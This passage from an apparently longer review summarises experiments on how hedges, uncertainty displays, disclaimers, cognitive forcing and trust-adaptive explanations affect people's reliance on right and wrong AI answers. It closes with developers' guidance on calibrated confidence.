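A chatbot's answers can also express uncertainty. *I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested this before the Theta experiment, by asking 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants saw answers from a fictional AI search engine. These answers were based on real responses from Microsoft's Copilot, and half were wrong. Everyone could follow links or search the web.

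One group saw answers with no expression of doubt. Two other groups saw answers, half of which began with a hedge, written in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") for one group and impersonally ("It's not clear, but it seems...") for the other. The rest of the text was identical.

| Wording | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| No hedges | 88.5% | 67.0% |
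| Impersonal hedges | 88.7% | 59.9% |
| First-person hedges | 90.2% | 52.2% |

With first-person hedges, overall accuracy rose significantly, from 63.9% to 72.8%. The gain with impersonal hedges was smaller and could be due to chance. The separate figures for right and wrong answers come from an exploratory analysis, so they are less certain than the overall gain.

The researchers placed the hedges at random, so hedged answers were no more likely to be wrong than unhedged ones. Any benefit must have come from how people responded to the hedges. Those in the first-person group relied less on the AI's answer when it was hedged, and reported searching the web for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of unhedged ones. They also accepted fewer of the unhedged wrong answers than people who never saw a hedge (56% compared with 67%), so the hedges may have made them warier of the system overall.

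Impersonal hedges worked less well on individual answers. They lowered acceptance of wrong answers from 67% to 52%, but also lowered acceptance of right answers from 95% to 83%.

People without any AI answered 74.2% of the questions correctly, slightly more than the group that saw first-person hedges. Based on the group averages, people would probably do better with unhedged AI answers than with no AI only if the AI were right more than about 75% of the time. With first-person hedges, that threshold falls to about 58%. These estimates apply to questions that people can look up.

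How often people rely on an answer depends heavily on the exact phrase that introduces it. In a test with trivia questions in *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024), people relied on 4% of answers introduced with "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% with "I'm pretty sure it's" and 84% with "I'm pretty confident it's". All the percentages are multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 responses to each phrase, so small differences mean little. But a designer who treated "pretty sure" and "pretty confident" as equivalent could badly misjudge their effect.

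### Showing where the AI is unsure

Readers can't tell from a single hedge which part of an answer is doubtful. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) tested more detailed displays with 192 people, who answered eight medical questions with help from GPT-4o-mini. Half of its answers were wrong. One group saw a bar showing uncertainty about the whole answer, another saw a diagram with an uncertainty score for each reasoning step, a third saw red shading on individual words, and a fourth saw no uncertainty display.

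| Uncertainty shown for | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 83% | 52% |
| The whole answer | 77% | 55% |
| Each reasoning step | 82% | 52% |
| Each word | 89% | 57% |

None of the displays led people to accept fewer wrong answers, and none significantly changed accuracy. Shading individual words as a warning made people agree with the AI more often overall.

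The diagram of reasoning steps also discouraged checking. People who saw it opened links on 32% of questions, compared with 56% for people who were shown no uncertainty, and searched the web less. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram was clear enough for people to judge the answer without looking elsewhere. If so, it did not improve their judgement, since they accepted as many wrong answers as the group without a display.

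Poor uncertainty figures are one likely reason for the failure. Language models often report high confidence in wrong answers, and the researchers deliberately kept such cases to reflect how current methods behave. Another problem is that the word shading reflects how likely the model was to choose each word rather than how likely the statement is to be true. A model may split its probability between two synonyms in a true sentence but assign a high probability to a false date.

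The apparent conflict between these results and the success of random first-person hedges may come from what the doubt led people to do. "I'm not sure" gives readers a reason to look elsewhere, while a detailed diagram can make the answer seem already checked. But the two experiments used different questions and models, so this is only a possible explanation.

### A disclaimer, highlighting and an unstated answer

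Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, compared three methods in one experiment with 400 people. Each person answered two law school admission questions and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. They answered alone, then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. The advice was plain for one group, and the other groups saw it in one of these forms:

- with a fixed disclaimer that began "Remember to verify this information";
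- with uncertain words highlighted in red or pink;
- with the argument for an answer but not the answer itself, so that people had to work it out.

The table covers the law questions on which a person's first answer differed from the advice:

| Form of advice | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 56% | 10 |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 27 |
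| Highlighting | 52% | 38% | 14 |
| Answer left out | 58% | 37% | 21 |

Highlighting and leaving out the answer significantly reduced overreliance, but people also followed correct advice less often. This second drop could be due to chance, though it is large enough to matter if it is real. Only the disclaimer both reduced overreliance and increased how often people followed correct advice.

Bo and colleagues measured appropriate reliance by dividing the rate at which people followed right advice by the rate at which they followed wrong advice. This ratio is flawed because it can rise when people become more reluctant to follow any advice. Someone who follows 50% of right advice and 40% of wrong advice has a ratio of 1.25. If they became much more reluctant but no better at telling right advice from wrong, they would follow about 21% and 15%, and the ratio would rise to about 1.4.

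The disclaimer was the only method that significantly raised the ratio, and only on the law questions. The study made twelve such comparisons, counting three ways of defining reliance on the jar estimates, and one result this strong would arise by chance fairly often. Participants were also not supposed to consult outside sources, so they could follow the disclaimer's advice only by rereading. Bo and colleagues doubt that a fixed disclaimer would keep working once people had seen it many times.

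None of the methods significantly changed how many law questions people answered correctly. Each question had five options, and people working alone chose the right one only 36% of the time. So when people rejected wrong advice, they often chose a wrong answer of their own.

The jar estimates are the clearest case of general scepticism. When the advice left out the final number, the share of people who moved towards it fell from 91% to 67% for good advice and from 85% to 57% for bad advice. Many people seem to have decided that the suggested number wasn't worth working out.

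### Making people think first

Leaving out the answer is a form of cognitive forcing, or designing a system so that people must think before they can accept its advice. In 2021, Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested three such designs with 199 people who chose ingredients to reduce the carbohydrates in a meal. In one design, people decided before they saw the AI's suggestion. In another they had to wait for it, and in the third they saw it only if they asked. Taken together, the designs reduced overreliance compared with ordinary explanations. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more than others did.

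Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), a study of scrutiny in real conversations with chatbots, similarly summarises the later view that cognitive forcing may reduce overreliance but require more effort.

Everyone in the experiment by Bo and colleagues answered alone before seeing any advice. The group given plain advice still followed 56% of the wrong advice on the law questions, so answering first is not enough to make people reject errors when they have little confidence in their own answers.

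### Help that depends on the user's trust

All these methods treat everyone alike, although trusting and suspicious people make opposite mistakes. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, adapted the help to each person's current trust in the AI. Members of the public answered 30 science questions with two options each, and doctors diagnosed 30 patients from lists of symptoms. For each problem, they gave their own answer, saw the AI's answer and confidence, and made a final choice. They then learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

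Doctors rated their trust before they saw the next problem, so errors they noticed on that problem couldn't have lowered the rating. Studies that ask about trust only at the end can't rule this out. When doctors disagreed with the AI, they accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses if their trust was high and 8% if it was lower. They accepted 32% of its right diagnoses if their trust was low, compared with 60% otherwise. Differences in skill could explain part of this, since weaker doctors have more reason to trust the AI and may also miss more of its errors.

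The AI gave a short argument for its answer when the person's trust was below 5, and reasons why the answer might be wrong when trust was above 8. For example, one question asked which property of water makes it a good solvent for salts. The right answer was its strong polarity, and the counter-argument was that a low pH could also help some salts dissolve. Unlike the two-sided explanations in the exam-problem study, the counter-arguments appeared only when trust was high.

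When people had little trust in the AI, showing them arguments for its answer reduced their rejection of right answers by 13% to 31%, depending on the task and on whether the AI was overconfident. When trust was high, showing them arguments against its answer reduced their acceptance of wrong answers by 10% to 23%. Both kinds of argument improved final decisions when shown at those times. Showing the same arguments all the time worked less well, and showing the doctors supporting arguments on every case lowered their accuracy.

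Those experiments used a simulated AI. A further test used a real language model, Llama 3.1, with 30 people in each group answering science questions:

| Outcome when the person and the AI disagreed | No adaptation | Help adapted to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted when trust was low | 35% | 56% |
| Wrong answers accepted when trust was high | 56% | 42% |
| Correct final answers when trust was low or high | 58% | 68% |

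In the published figures, the gap between how often people accepted right answers and how often they accepted wrong ones also widened, from about 17 percentage points to 32 across the low-trust and high-trust moments. People had therefore become better at choosing which answers to accept, not just more trusting at some times and more suspicious at others.

The way the model produced its counter-arguments may have helped people reject errors. For each question, it generated ten chains of reasoning and gave the most common answer. It could offer a counter-argument only if at least one of the ten had reached the other answer. A counter-argument was therefore a sign that the model's answer was less certain, and probably appeared more often beside wrong answers.

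The help could also change people's later trust, so the low-trust moments in one group may involve different people and questions from those in the other. With 30 people per group, even a small difference of this kind could affect the comparison.

Srinivasan and Thomason also tested pauses on the science questions. Making people wait ten seconds before a final decision reduced overreliance when their trust was high. A ten-second message that the AI was "thinking", meant to make it seem more careful, did not help when trust was low.

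An ordinary chatbot would have to do all this without a trust rating after every question. The researchers tried to estimate trust from the record of right and wrong answers, but their best estimate correlated with people's actual ratings at only about 0.51. Estimating trust would be even harder in everyday use, where people seldom learn which answers were correct. Srinivasan and Thomason also acknowledge that high trust isn't always a mistake.

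### When users prefer the less accurate design

A developer who compares designs by asking users what they like may choose one that leads them to accept more wrong answers. Kim and colleagues asked participants how willing they were to use the search engine with the medical answers. The average was 3.25 out of 5 without hedges and 2.91 with first-person hedges, the version that most improved participants' accuracy. One participant called the system "very non-committal" and felt unable to trust it. Impersonal hedges did not reduce willingness to use the system (3.36), but they improved accuracy less.

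All three methods that Bo and colleagues tested lowered people's ratings of how helpful the advice was, including the disclaimer, the only one with evidence of better reliance. More frequent AI users rated the advice higher, but they weren't detectably different in how they relied on it.

The effect on trust was largest in the study of extracted details. People who saw explanations rated their trust in the AI's answers at 5.4 out of 7, compared with 4.3 for people who saw retrieved paragraphs and 4.1 for those who saw the full article. They rated the explanations at least as useful as the other groups rated their material, although they accepted three-fifths of the wrong answers. They trusted the explanations themselves no more than the other groups trusted the paragraphs or the article, so a survey about the explanations alone would not have shown how much they raised trust in the answers.

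Trust and satisfaction scores are poor substitutes for counting the errors people accept. Accuracy and approval don't always conflict. Background facts led people to accept fewer errors and made them more confident in their verdicts, and there is no obvious reason why users should dislike them. Low ratings aren't evidence that a design works either, since people also disliked highlighting, which did little to help them tell correct answers from wrong ones.

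### What developers ask of their models

In the January 2026 constitution it uses to train its Claude models, Anthropic asks Claude to be calibrated and open about how confident it is. Anthropic accepts that people may rely on an AI much as they rely on a good doctor or an encyclopedia, but argues that this is healthy only if the source is reliable and people's trust responds to whether it is. It also considers whether people would endorse their reliance if they thought about it.

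The February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company's models should behave, ranks a confident right answer first, followed by a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. It advises expressing uncertainty when this would, or should, change what the user does.

Both companies' documents describe how a model should write, but neither includes an experiment on how users respond. The nearest evidence comes from studies of particular phrases. Random first-person hedges reduced the acceptance of wrong medical answers. Hedges that followed the model's real confidence should do better, because they would appear more often on wrong answers. Steyvers and colleagues found some support for this when they selected explanations whose tone matched the model's confidence. But requiring calibrated language can help only as far as the model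 can predict its own errors, and the uncertainty displays on medical questions did not reduce accepted errors.

Records of real conversations can't establish whether the rules work. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* points out that such records show what users write next but little about what they believe or decide afterwards. A user who stops asking questions may have checked the answer elsewhere or accepted it without checking.
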